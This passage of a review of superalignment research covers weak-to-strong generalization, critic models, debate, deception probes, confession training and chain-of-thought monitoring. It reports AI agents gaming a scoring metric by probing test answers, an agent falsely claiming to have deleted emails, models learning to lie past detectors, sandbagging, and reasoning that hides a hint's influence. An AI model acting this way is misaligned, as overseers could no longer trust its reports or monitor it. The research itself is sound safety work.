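These results are some of the strongest evidence for the idea behind weak-to-strong generalization. They show that a model can have an ability well beyond its supervisors' and that developers can draw it out without correct labels. But the method finds whatever distinction is most natural to the model, which may not be the one people want. The researchers showed this by inventing a person who likes any poem that mentions the sun. The model had no way to infer this preference, and it did no better than chance.

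Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, looked at less whimsical failures. They argued that the usual test datasets are too convenient, and built new ones with three common difficulties:

- **A more noticeable feature than truth.** Given political statements and asked which were true, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead.
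- **Unbalanced examples.** In one task, the models had to pick out malicious computer commands after seeing training data in which 99% or all of the commands were safe.
- **Questions with no answer.** The researchers mixed maths problems with political opinions, on which a good method should express little confidence either way.

They also tested easy-to-hard generalization, in which developers train a model on easy problems that people can label correctly and hope it learns to solve hard ones. None of the methods did reliably well on any of the three difficulties, and combining methods helped only in part. The tests used Llama models from 2024 that answered without reasoning first, so newer systems might do better. Still, any real safety task is likely to have these difficulties. Burns and colleagues had found a similar limit in chess, where training on easy puzzles improved their models'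 average score but not their score on the hardest puzzles.

As a compromise, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses weak labels only where the strong model decides they are needed. The method did well in the researchers' tests, but they point out that their weak and strong models differed only in size, while future models may also differ in how well they reason and plan.

### Giving the problem to AI researchers

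In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used the weak-to-strong experiment to test the other part of the Superalignment plan, the automated alignment researcher. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, they asked AI agents to find better ways of training a strong model on a weak model's labels. Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner worked on both this paper and the original.

The researchers chose two small open models, with half a billion and four billion parameters. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences, and the best PGR they reached was 0.23. Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem in parallel. Each had a different vague starting point, its own workspace and access to a shared forum. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, the copies reached a PGR of 0.97.

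The agents' score should be discounted somewhat. They could submit as many attempts as they liked and see the PGR each time, so they were in effect tuning their methods to the test. They also cheated in ways none of the researchers had foreseen. On the maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the supervisor. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others worked out individual test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers disqualified the cheating entries they detected.

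Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study published in April, reports a fairer test of the methods, on tasks the agents had not been optimising for. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice what the human-tuned methods achieved. The second-best reached 0.75 on maths but made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the score by half a point, which was within the range of chance. They had tried only one method, with a simple way of scoring, and thought a better attempt might succeed.

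The study is good evidence that AI can quickly find much better methods, at least for small models. Whether those methods work on the models that matter remains open. The agents also had a reliable measure of success, which alignment researchers usually won't have. Computing PGR requires the correct answers, and with a truly superhuman student there would be no strong ceiling for comparison. The cheating suggests that agents might game a less reliable measure. Anthropic has since had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks of common alignment failures, which are closer to practical safety work but still provide a score.

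### Trained critics

Scalable oversight would make some of this less necessary by giving the supervisor better information. The Superalignment team's main experiment in this area was CriticGPT, a model that points out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how it worked.

Training a critic is difficult because raters have to judge its criticism. A rater may not be able to tell whether an obscure claim about a program is true, and may not notice a serious bug that the critic missed. To deal with this, the team had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and explain each one as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also tested each bug against an existing critic and aimed for ones it missed at least one time in three.

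The contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code, knowing what the critics should find. The team used their ratings to train CriticGPT with RLHF. When CriticGPT reviewed a program, the team had it generate up to 28 critiques and picked the best by combining the reward model's score with a bonus for each additional comment. A larger bonus produced longer critiques that caught more bugs but also raised more false alarms.

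On code with planted bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, and CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs than the human reviewers did. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. The human reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. The authors thought some people could surely beat the models, but these contractors were the people OpenAI was paying to rate ChatGPT's answers, which made them the relevant comparison for RLHF.

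The team roughly estimated that an ordinary ChatGPT model would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many planted bugs as the model trained to criticize.

CriticGPT was also useful outside code. The team ran it on ChatGPT training examples that a first rater had called "flawless". When it claimed to find a problem, a second rater who saw the critique marked the answer down substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% for second raters without critiques. The two figures are not quite comparable, since the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and a confident critique may sway the person reading it.

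### Invented bugs and other limits

Critics also invent bugs. CriticGPT made fewer false or trivial complaints than ordinary ChatGPT, but many more than human reviewers. A false alarm wastes time and can persuade a rater to mark down a good answer. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's reviews often deleted comments and less often added their own. The edited reviews were more thorough than those people wrote alone and contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's. They were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own reviews, so the contractors helped mostly by filtering out its errors.

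McAleese and colleagues did not know how many false alarms were worth accepting to catch one more bug. The answer depends on how models trained with the help of the critiques turn out, and the team could not afford to run that experiment for each possible trade-off. They never tested whether critiques lead to a better final model, and instead assumed that raters who catch more bugs will produce better training data. That is plausible, but they noted that a critic with consistent biases could put the same error into thousands of ratings, and training with RLHF readily exploits consistent errors.

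The programs were also short enough to fit in a single answer, while OpenAI's own example involves a million lines of code. Bugs that arise from the interaction of several files are harder to point to and harder for a person to confirm.

It is unclear whether the method scales, because it depends on planted bugs. Critics trained without them were much worse, apparently because raters agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for. So people were not very good at judging critiques without that help, even for short programs. Planting bugs solves this only while people understand the code well enough to break it subtly. The paper suggests training models to plant the bugs instead, which would extend the method but add another model that people have to trust.

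There is little later evidence on critics. In the 2026 study with automated researchers, one of the four earlier methods was training the strong model to write critiques for its weak supervisor, and none of the four exceeded a PGR of 0.23 on chat preferences. This is only weak evidence against the approach, because a four-billion-parameter model is a much less capable critic than one built on GPT-4, but it shows that adding a critic is not enough to close the gap in every setting.

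### Debate

A critic trained on human ratings has the same weakness as the model it reviews, because both are rewarded for convincing people. Debate is meant to correct this by adding a second model that is rewarded for exposing flaws in the first model's arguments. Geoffrey Irving, now at Resolution, proposed it in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and can attack each other's claims. A human judge, who doesn't need to be able to answer the question alone, decides which system has won. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than the truth against an equally capable opponent that can find the weak points in an argument.

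McAleese and colleagues review encouraging experiments showing that debate can help people answer reading-comprehension questions more accurately, and that judges tend to do better when the debaters are more persuasive. The second finding is important because more persuasive debaters could instead have made judges less accurate. It suggests that, at least in this setting, extra skill at arguing helps the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one.

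But most of that work used multiple-choice questions about short science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. McAleese and colleagues call this a toy setting and say that such methods still need to be shown to work on realistic tasks. They also admit that their own critic, which comments once and cannot answer questions, may be much weaker than a debate, though they did not compare the two.

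The stories make debate easier because a judge who hasn't read them can still understand them, so a debater can often settle a dispute by pointing to the right passage. But someone judging a debate about superhuman research might have every page and still not understand the argument. A dishonest debater could then defend a false claim with a chain of reasoning so long that the opponent cannot show the judge the error.

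## Looking inside the model: interpretability, lie detectors and honesty

Critics and debaters help people judge what a model says, but people still have to rely on words. Interpretability might let researchers check those words against what happens inside the model. In the grants call, OpenAI asked whether researchers could use interpretability to build "an AI lie detector". Anyone building one first has to decide what counts as a lie, so the question also involves honesty.

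### Honesty and accuracy

Suppose someone asks two models whether people use only 10% of their brains. The first model picked up this myth in training, represents it as true and answers yes. The second represents the myth as false but answers yes anyway, perhaps because raters liked that answer. Both are wrong, but only the second is dishonest. A model that represented the myth as true but answered no would be right and still dishonest.

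Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, define dishonesty as output that contradicts knowledge encoded in the model. A fact-checker who knew the truth could catch wrong answers but couldn't tell whether the model was dishonest or mistaken. A lie detector should go off only when the model is dishonest. It would rely on a sign that the model's answer conflicts with its internal representation, so it could work even when nobody knew the truth. The idea therefore appealed to people who expected to supervise models on questions they could not answer themselves.

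### How a linear probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At every layer of the network it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that reads those numbers and leaves the model itself unchanged. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes for deception as follows:

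1. They wrote a pair of instructions. One told the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other a deceptive person.
2. After each instruction they inserted the same statement, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal.
3. They ran the model on both versions and recorded the activations at one layer for each token of the statement. They left out the last five tokens, so that the recording stopped before the statement turned out to be true or false.
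4. They fitted a logistic regression to predict which instruction the model had received. The regression gives every number in the list a weight, adds up the weighted numbers and converts the total into a probability.
5. To score a new answer, they averaged over its tokens. Anyone using the probe as an alarm then has to choose a threshold.

The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far an answer's activations lie along that direction. Since the statement is the same in both versions, the probe can only detect the effect of the instruction. The researchers interpret this effect as an intent to deceive, but it could also come from being told to play a role.

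Other researchers train probes to detect whether a statement is true. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether such a probe still works when the model's answer is wrong. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes if it contained the name Bob. For example, when an addition problem contained Bob's name, the model accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. They trained probes on the Alice prompts and applied them to the Bob prompts.

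The best type of probe closed 89% of the gap between the untruthful and truthful contexts, and 75% when the researchers trained it only on easy questions and tested it on hard ones. So a model can give a wrong answer while its middle layers still carry the right one. The set-up was favourable, though, because the same fine-tuning rewarded correct answers for Alice, which may have helped keep the right answer available inside the model.

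### Searching for truth without labels

These probes need examples with known answers, and there may be none for superhuman work. Collin Burns had worked on this problem before he joined the Superalignment team. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values.

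The method starts with yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and makes two versions of each, one answered "Yes" (x⁺) and one answered "No" (x⁻). It records the model's activations for both. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activations from every "No" version, to remove the difference made by the word itself. Finally it fits a probe p, which gives each version a probability of being true, by minimising this loss, averaged over all the questions:

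L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises it unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. A probe that gives the two versions 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01. If it gives both 0.5, the loss is 0.25, and if it gives both 0.9, the loss is 1.45. The formula doesn't include the correct answers, so the loss cannot determine which end of the direction means "true". In their tests, the researchers tried both interpretations and kept the more accurate one.

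Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on correct labels was right 83.7% of the time. When the researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. A lie detector should stay accurate when a model's answers get worse, as CCS did here, but this is a single demonstration, because most of the other models were not misled by the wrong answers.

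### What else satisfies the loss

Burns and colleagues had assumed that few features of a model other than truth would be consistent in this way. A year later, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, whether that property is the right answer or the presence of the letter Q. If a property h is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, a probe can output h for the "Yes" version of each question and 1 − h for the "No" version. The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero.

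In practice, the method finds whichever property is most prominent in the activations. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference within each pair, the one between "Yes" and "No". As *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out, CCS then assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

Farquhar and colleagues showed how easily this assumption fails. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. CCS's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and many of its probes identified the added word with complete accuracy. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a reviewer called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

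That second failure is more worrying for superalignment. A particular person's beliefs are also consistent under negation, and a model that predicts human writing well is likely to represent them. A search for truth in a superhuman model could therefore find what a human expert would say. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to persist in more sophisticated methods. Consistent with that prediction, Canavan and colleagues later found that most unsupervised methods sorted political statements by leaning when used to identify which were true.

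Labels also helped in the experiment with Alice and Bob. When trained on Alice's easy questions, CCS closed 54% of the gap on Bob's hard ones, compared with 75% for the best labelled probe. CCS closed only 15% when Mallen and colleagues trained it on everyone's questions together, as its inventors intended.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can use a probe to look only for concepts they have already thought of. A more ambitious aim is to list the concepts a model uses and then look for deception among them. This is difficult because a single number in the activations usually helps represent many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is designed to separate these concepts.

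The Superalignment team's interpretability group built the largest of its autoencoders for GPT-4, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. The input x is the list of activations for one token, taken about five-sixths of the way through the network. An encoder turns it into scores for 16 million candidate features, called latents. The autoencoder keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and a decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from the few that remain:

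z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here W_enc and W_dec are learned tables of weights, b is a learned offset, and training minimises the squared difference between x and its reconstruction x̂. The output is an approximate copy of the activations and a short list of the latents that produced it. Because only a few latents can be active at once, each tends to specialise. Researchers work out what a latent stands for by reading the passages that activate it.

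The group trained this autoencoder on 40 billion tokens. Many latents in large autoencoders stop responding to any input, and the group's fixes reduced the share that did so from as much as 90% to 7%.

To measure what the reconstruction had lost, the researchers substituted it for GPT-4's real activations. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The autoencoder scored 98.2% on an older measure, but that measure compares the reconstruction with setting all the activations to zero, which damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score.

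A lie detector built on these latents would fail if deception was represented in the missing part. Gao and colleagues also found that larger models need larger autoencoders to reach the same quality, and that plausible descriptions of a latent can be wrong. In their example, a latent responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a standard test gave the explanation "stop" a high score.

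So far, the latents have not made better lie detectors. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested a detector based on a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and found it generally did worse than an ordinary probe on the raw activations. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a progress update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team whose title reports "Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks" and a decision to give the research lower priority. The method may still be useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for, which a probe cannot do.

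### How well deception probes work

Early results for probes were impressive. Cundy and Gleave cite one set of results in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while raising false alarms on only 1% of honest ones. Even that accuracy might not be enough if lies are rare. If 100 answers in 100,000 are deceptive, such a probe catches nearly all of them but also flags 999 honest answers, so only about one in eleven flagged answers is deceptive.

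The results also depend heavily on the kind of lie. Natarajan and colleagues tested probes on ten datasets of deceptive and honest answers from Gemma 2, an open model with nine billion parameters. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive answer higher than a randomly chosen honest one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The standard probe's AUC averaged 0.689. It reached 0.984 on a dataset in which the prompt told the model to lie, but fell to 0.374 on one in which the model was pressured to contradict facts it knew. An AUC that low means the probe more often than not gave the honest answer a higher deception score than the dishonest one. In one case, the model played a Boeing spokesperson with orders to protect the company's reputation. When asked whether Boeing had known of software problems with the 737 MAX, it answered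 truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The probe also flagged a lot of harmless fiction.

The researchers then trained 2,000 probes to find what made the difference. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in performance, and the choice of training facts for only 2.5%. The researchers wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, concealment and bluffing. The best single probe raised the average AUC to 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but they made that choice after seeing the results. On artificial datasets where they knew the type of deception in advance, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases.

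Natarajan and colleagues recommend that developers decide which kind of deception worries them most and build a probe for it. This is sensible for known kinds of deception. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, which suggests that the activations usually contain a usable signal. But developers have no examples of a new kind of lie to train a probe on.

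### False reports by AI agents

Those tests used conversations, but models increasingly work as agents that use software and then report what they did. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on 477 everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as email, shopping and payments. Each task included pressure to cut corners, such as a corrupted file, a notice from a superior or a limit on searches. An AI judge compared the agent's report with a log of what the agent had seen and done, and counted the report as deceptive if it misled the user about something material, whether or not the agent intended to.

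Claude Opus 5 made no deceptive reports in the 472 runs on which the judge reached a verdict. The rate was 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota and deleted nothing, but told the user that it had deleted all the eligible email threads.

The researchers had no access to the commercial models' internal activations, so they fed transcripts from Gemini agents to an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on that model's activations. The probe for outright false claims had an AUC of 0.979, but it looks less reliable once someone has to set a threshold.

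| False alarms allowed, per harmless turn | Runs with false claims caught | Runs with any deception caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 19% | 18% |
| 2% | 57% | 36% |
| 5% | 100% | 74% |

The second column is based on only 37 runs. The false-alarm rates are per turn, and runs averaged 16 turns, so the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm is probably higher than the rates in the table. A detector with an AUC close to 1 can still miss four lies in five at the setting a busy company would prefer.

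It is also debatable whether this probe detects lies. It reads how one model responds to another model's transcript, which includes both the log and the report. That may be enough to detect a mismatch between the log and the report, but the probe has no access to what Gemini represented as true, so it is closer to an automated fact-checker, though still useful.

A lie detector can work from a model's answers alone, without reading its activations. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) describes one that asks a model a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and feeds the answers to a simple classifier. The researchers trained it on GPT-3.5, which they had told to lie about facts, and it also worked on other models and on lies told to make a sale.

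### The shortage of confirmed lies

To test these detectors, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't have enough examples of the right kind. The dangerous case is strategic deception, in which a model tries to make someone believe something false in order to achieve a goal. Researchers can't label an answer as strategic deception without knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

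A model can mislead people without aiming to, just as a stick insect fools predators without trying. A dog may whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden, not because it wants its owner to believe it needs the toilet. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may be doing something similar, and so may the models that Mallen and colleagues trained to make mistakes for Bob. Researchers can investigate by changing the situation and checking whether the behaviour depends on what the listener believes, but each example takes careful work.

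Many test scenarios also ask the model to play a role, and a model that treats the exchange as fiction may not be trying to deceive anybody. In one scenario from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the President that all was well, but it also described itself snapping to attention and locking eyes with him. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was most likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

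Prompts can also change what a model represents as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to persuade the model otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If the first prompt changed the model's beliefs about itself, then "I am Qwen" was an honest answer, and a lie detector that didn't flag it was correct.

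They considered several ways around the problem. Researchers could ignore a model's motives and look only for statements it represents as false. Such examples are easier to produce, but the doubts about role-play and changed beliefs remain. This approach would also miss deception by omission, unless someone asked the model a direct question afterward. Researchers could instead label examples as deceptive when a model writes out a plan to deceive, but the resulting detector might only detect written plans. Training models to deceive leaves the same uncertainty about their beliefs and goals.

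Mallen and colleagues' method can be trained without examples of lies. It flags answers whose internal activity looks unusual compared with trusted, easy questions, and it separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of 0.95. But researchers still need confirmed lies to test whether it would catch a strategic deceiver.

A high score on current tests is therefore weak evidence that probes can detect strategic deception, though they may still work. This objection matters less for everyday misreporting, because researchers can use a log to show that an agent's report was false without knowing the agent's motives. It matters most for the Superalignment team's goal of catching deceptively aligned models.

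### Training with a lie detector

Leike wanted to keep lie detectors out of training, in case models learned to beat them. Cundy and Gleave, of the research organisation FAR.AI, tested what happens when developers train models with them. They expected companies to be tempted to do this because a detector costs less than raters careful enough to catch every lie.

The researchers built a dataset of 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one conversation, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The researchers trained a probe on 5% of the data and used it to help simulated raters label the rest. An undetected lie scored 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1, so a rater preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time.

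The researchers trained Llama 3.1, an open model with eight billion parameters, on these preferences in two ways. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers of its own and learns from their scores. With DPO, it learns from the fixed pairs of answers in the dataset.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Lies among the trained model's answers |
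| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the trained model's lying rate jumped to more than 85% once the detector caught fewer than roughly 70–75% of lies, and the model almost always escaped detection. DPO kept the rate below 25% with realistic detectors, probably because GRPO lets a model try many answers and discover which ones get past the detector, while DPO gives it little chance to do so.

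A third factor was how strongly training penalised the model for drifting from its original, honest version. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, but under a weak penalty about 90% of answers were undetected lies.

Many of the lies the detector missed still scored higher than honest answers. A stricter threshold would therefore have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms, and a developer would have to suspect a problem before setting one. Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch over 90% of lies, together with a separate monitor that isn't used in training.

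The experiment used one dataset, a small model and simulated raters, and it counted only lies that the conversation directly contradicted. It also tested the probe on the same kind of data it was trained on, where probes do best. A detector that catches 95% of lies in the laboratory could fall below the danger point on unfamiliar lies without its developer noticing. Leike's rule now looks stricter than necessary in some conditions, but it is still the safer default when nobody can measure how many lies a detector misses.

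### Training models to confess

Developers can also try to train for honesty directly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT‑5 Thinking that learned to report its own misbehaviour. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to produce a confession, a second output in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one and notes any uncertainties.

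A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a task therefore keeps any reward it received for cheating and can receive more by admitting it.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they expect training to favour honest confessions. If an honest attempt at a hard programming task passes the tests 10% of the time, while a trick fools the grader 50% of the time, training favours the trick. In the confession, a false denial might also fool the judge half the time, but the model can instead point to the exact line where it cheated, which is easy to write and easy to check. If the judge accepts such admissions more than half the time, training favours admitting the trick over denying it.

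OpenAI tested this with a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write text with a set number of words in each sentence. It learned to put "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and the judge missed more and more of the failures. The same judge scored the confessions, but they became more accurate during training, until the confessions reported nearly every failure.

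Averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all cases, so the proportion of failures that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. That proportion would be about 9% if the model broke its instructions in half the cases, and 44% if it did so in a tenth. Most of the missed confessions came from confusion rather than dishonesty, for instance when the model had not noticed its mistake.

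Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to say plainly that it had failed an objective. But results appeared to get worse on a test of sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. The prompt in this test said that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say it did so to stay under the limit. The researchers considered these cases borderline, but the missing motive is the most important part of the confession for detecting strategic deception.

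The confession also covers only what the request asks about. Barak and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning can reveal problems nobody thought to ask about. When they gave an AI monitor confessions alongside that reasoning or instead of it, the results were mixed, and in many cases a monitor with confessions did worse than one with the reasoning. Some of those tests measured whether a hint had influenced an answer, which confessions are not meant to show.

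OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept, tested with a relatively small amount of compute, and says it reveals misbehaviour but does not prevent it. The case for it is strongest when a model has left evidence that a judge can check, such as a rigged test or a wrong word count. A model with a hidden aim might leave no such evidence. It could then falsely report that it followed all its instructions as easily as it could tell the truth, and the judge would have no basis for giving the lie a lower score because it has no correct answers to compare the report with.

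## Whether written reasoning shows how a model decides

Most advanced models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor can read this text without asking the model to admit wrongdoing. Chain-of-thought faithfulness is how accurately the text reflects the way the model reached its answer. OpenAI listed it among the minor topics at the end of its grants call.

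In 2023, most chains of thought came from chat models that users had told to "think step by step". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) points out that such a model has to keep its reasoning helpful and harmless, like everything else it writes for a user. Writing out the reasoning could improve an answer, but there was little reason to treat the text as a record of how the model reached it.

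From late 2024, labs trained reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The training rewards the final answer and is supposed to ignore the reasoning, so it strongly encourages steps that lead to a right answer and gives no reward for making the reasoning look good. The chains of thought gave developers a long, mostly readable record of a model's work, which they began to use for safety. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company uses AI monitors to check GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and actions, both inside the company and whenever customers use the model with tools.

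### Planting a hint

The most common test of faithfulness works like this:

1. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, and it answers B.
2. They ask again, this time adding that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. If the model now answers C, they conclude that the hint changed its answer. If it doesn't, they leave the question out of the score.
4. They check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. Reasoning that argues for C on its merits and never mentions the professor is unfaithful.

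If the hint changes 80 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 20 of them, the model's faithfulness rate is 25%. Researchers can measure this without understanding the model's internals, because they added the hint themselves.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the method to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues showed that models followed cues such as an expert's suggested answer without mentioning them. Reasoning models, which that study did not test, do better. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a non-reasoning DeepSeek model. They also found evidence that training with reward models makes responses less faithful, which may help explain why non-reasoning models did worse.

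The best-known results on reasoning models come from Anthropic, where Chen and colleagues tested two models with six kinds of hint in 2025. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful chains of thought were longer than faithful ones, so a longer explanation is not necessarily more complete. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers improved faithfulness a little before the gains levelled off. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time. This last result is the most worrying because a monitor should catch that kind of behaviour.

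DeepSeek-R1's scores have varied widely between studies. Besides the 39% and the 59%, Young cites a test on 445 logic puzzles in which the model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from its faithfulness rate unless they know which hints were used.

Young's own study also found large differences between models. Twelve open-weight reasoning models answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed 10,276 answers, about 29% of those given with a hint. The least faithful model acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases and the most faithful in 89.9%. A model's family and training predicted its faithfulness better than its size did. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that invited them to stay consistent with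 an earlier answer, doing so in 35.5% of cases.

These percentages are imprecise because somebody has to decide whether a passing mention of the professor counts as an acknowledgement. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

A simple keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. "Suppress" may be too strong, since final answers leave out most of the reasoning anyway, but the gap is a good reason for a monitor to read the reasoning as well as the answer.

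A model's written reasoning can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted anything. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, then say yes again when asked the reverse. If it gives a plausible argument each time, it cannot be reporting how it reached both answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used similar inconsistencies to study models on ordinary questions. Reasoning models were again generally more faithful, but not entirely.

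### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Researchers use hint tests to check whether a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. They can also check whether the reasoning affects the answer at all. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes and rewording it.

Suppose a model is working out the cost of 12 tickets at £15 each plus a £5 booking fee, and it writes that 12 × 15 is 180. Researchers can make it answer at that point to see whether it needed the remaining steps. Or they can change the 180 to 160 and let it continue. If it then answers £165, it was relying on the text. If it answers £185, it may have worked out the total without using that line.

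Lanham and colleagues found that the reasoning's effect varied widely from task to task. According to a summary in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), models could often reach the right answer despite the changes. This result is harder to interpret than that of a hint test, because a model that still answers £185 might have ignored the line, or might have read it, noticed the mistake and corrected it, as a careful reasoner should. The same paper cites Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how it works inside.

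The results also came from models that had not learned to depend on long reasoning. If a model can do a sum without writing anything, the reasons it passes or fails these tests may not apply to a task that takes it thousands of words.

### Enough to catch a problem

Faithfulness is a demanding standard because it requires the written reasoning to match the process that produced the answer. A safety team can often manage with a weaker standard, monitorability, which OpenAI defines as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated.

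Reasoning can be monitorable without being faithful. Suppose a coding model writes that it will rig the tests and then does so. Even if the text had no effect on what the model did, a monitor that reads it will catch the rigging. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 post in which Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at the evaluation organisation METR argued that chains of thought may be highly informative despite being unfaithful. Young describes the reverse in research by Meek and colleagues, where models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because their reasoning left out key factors.

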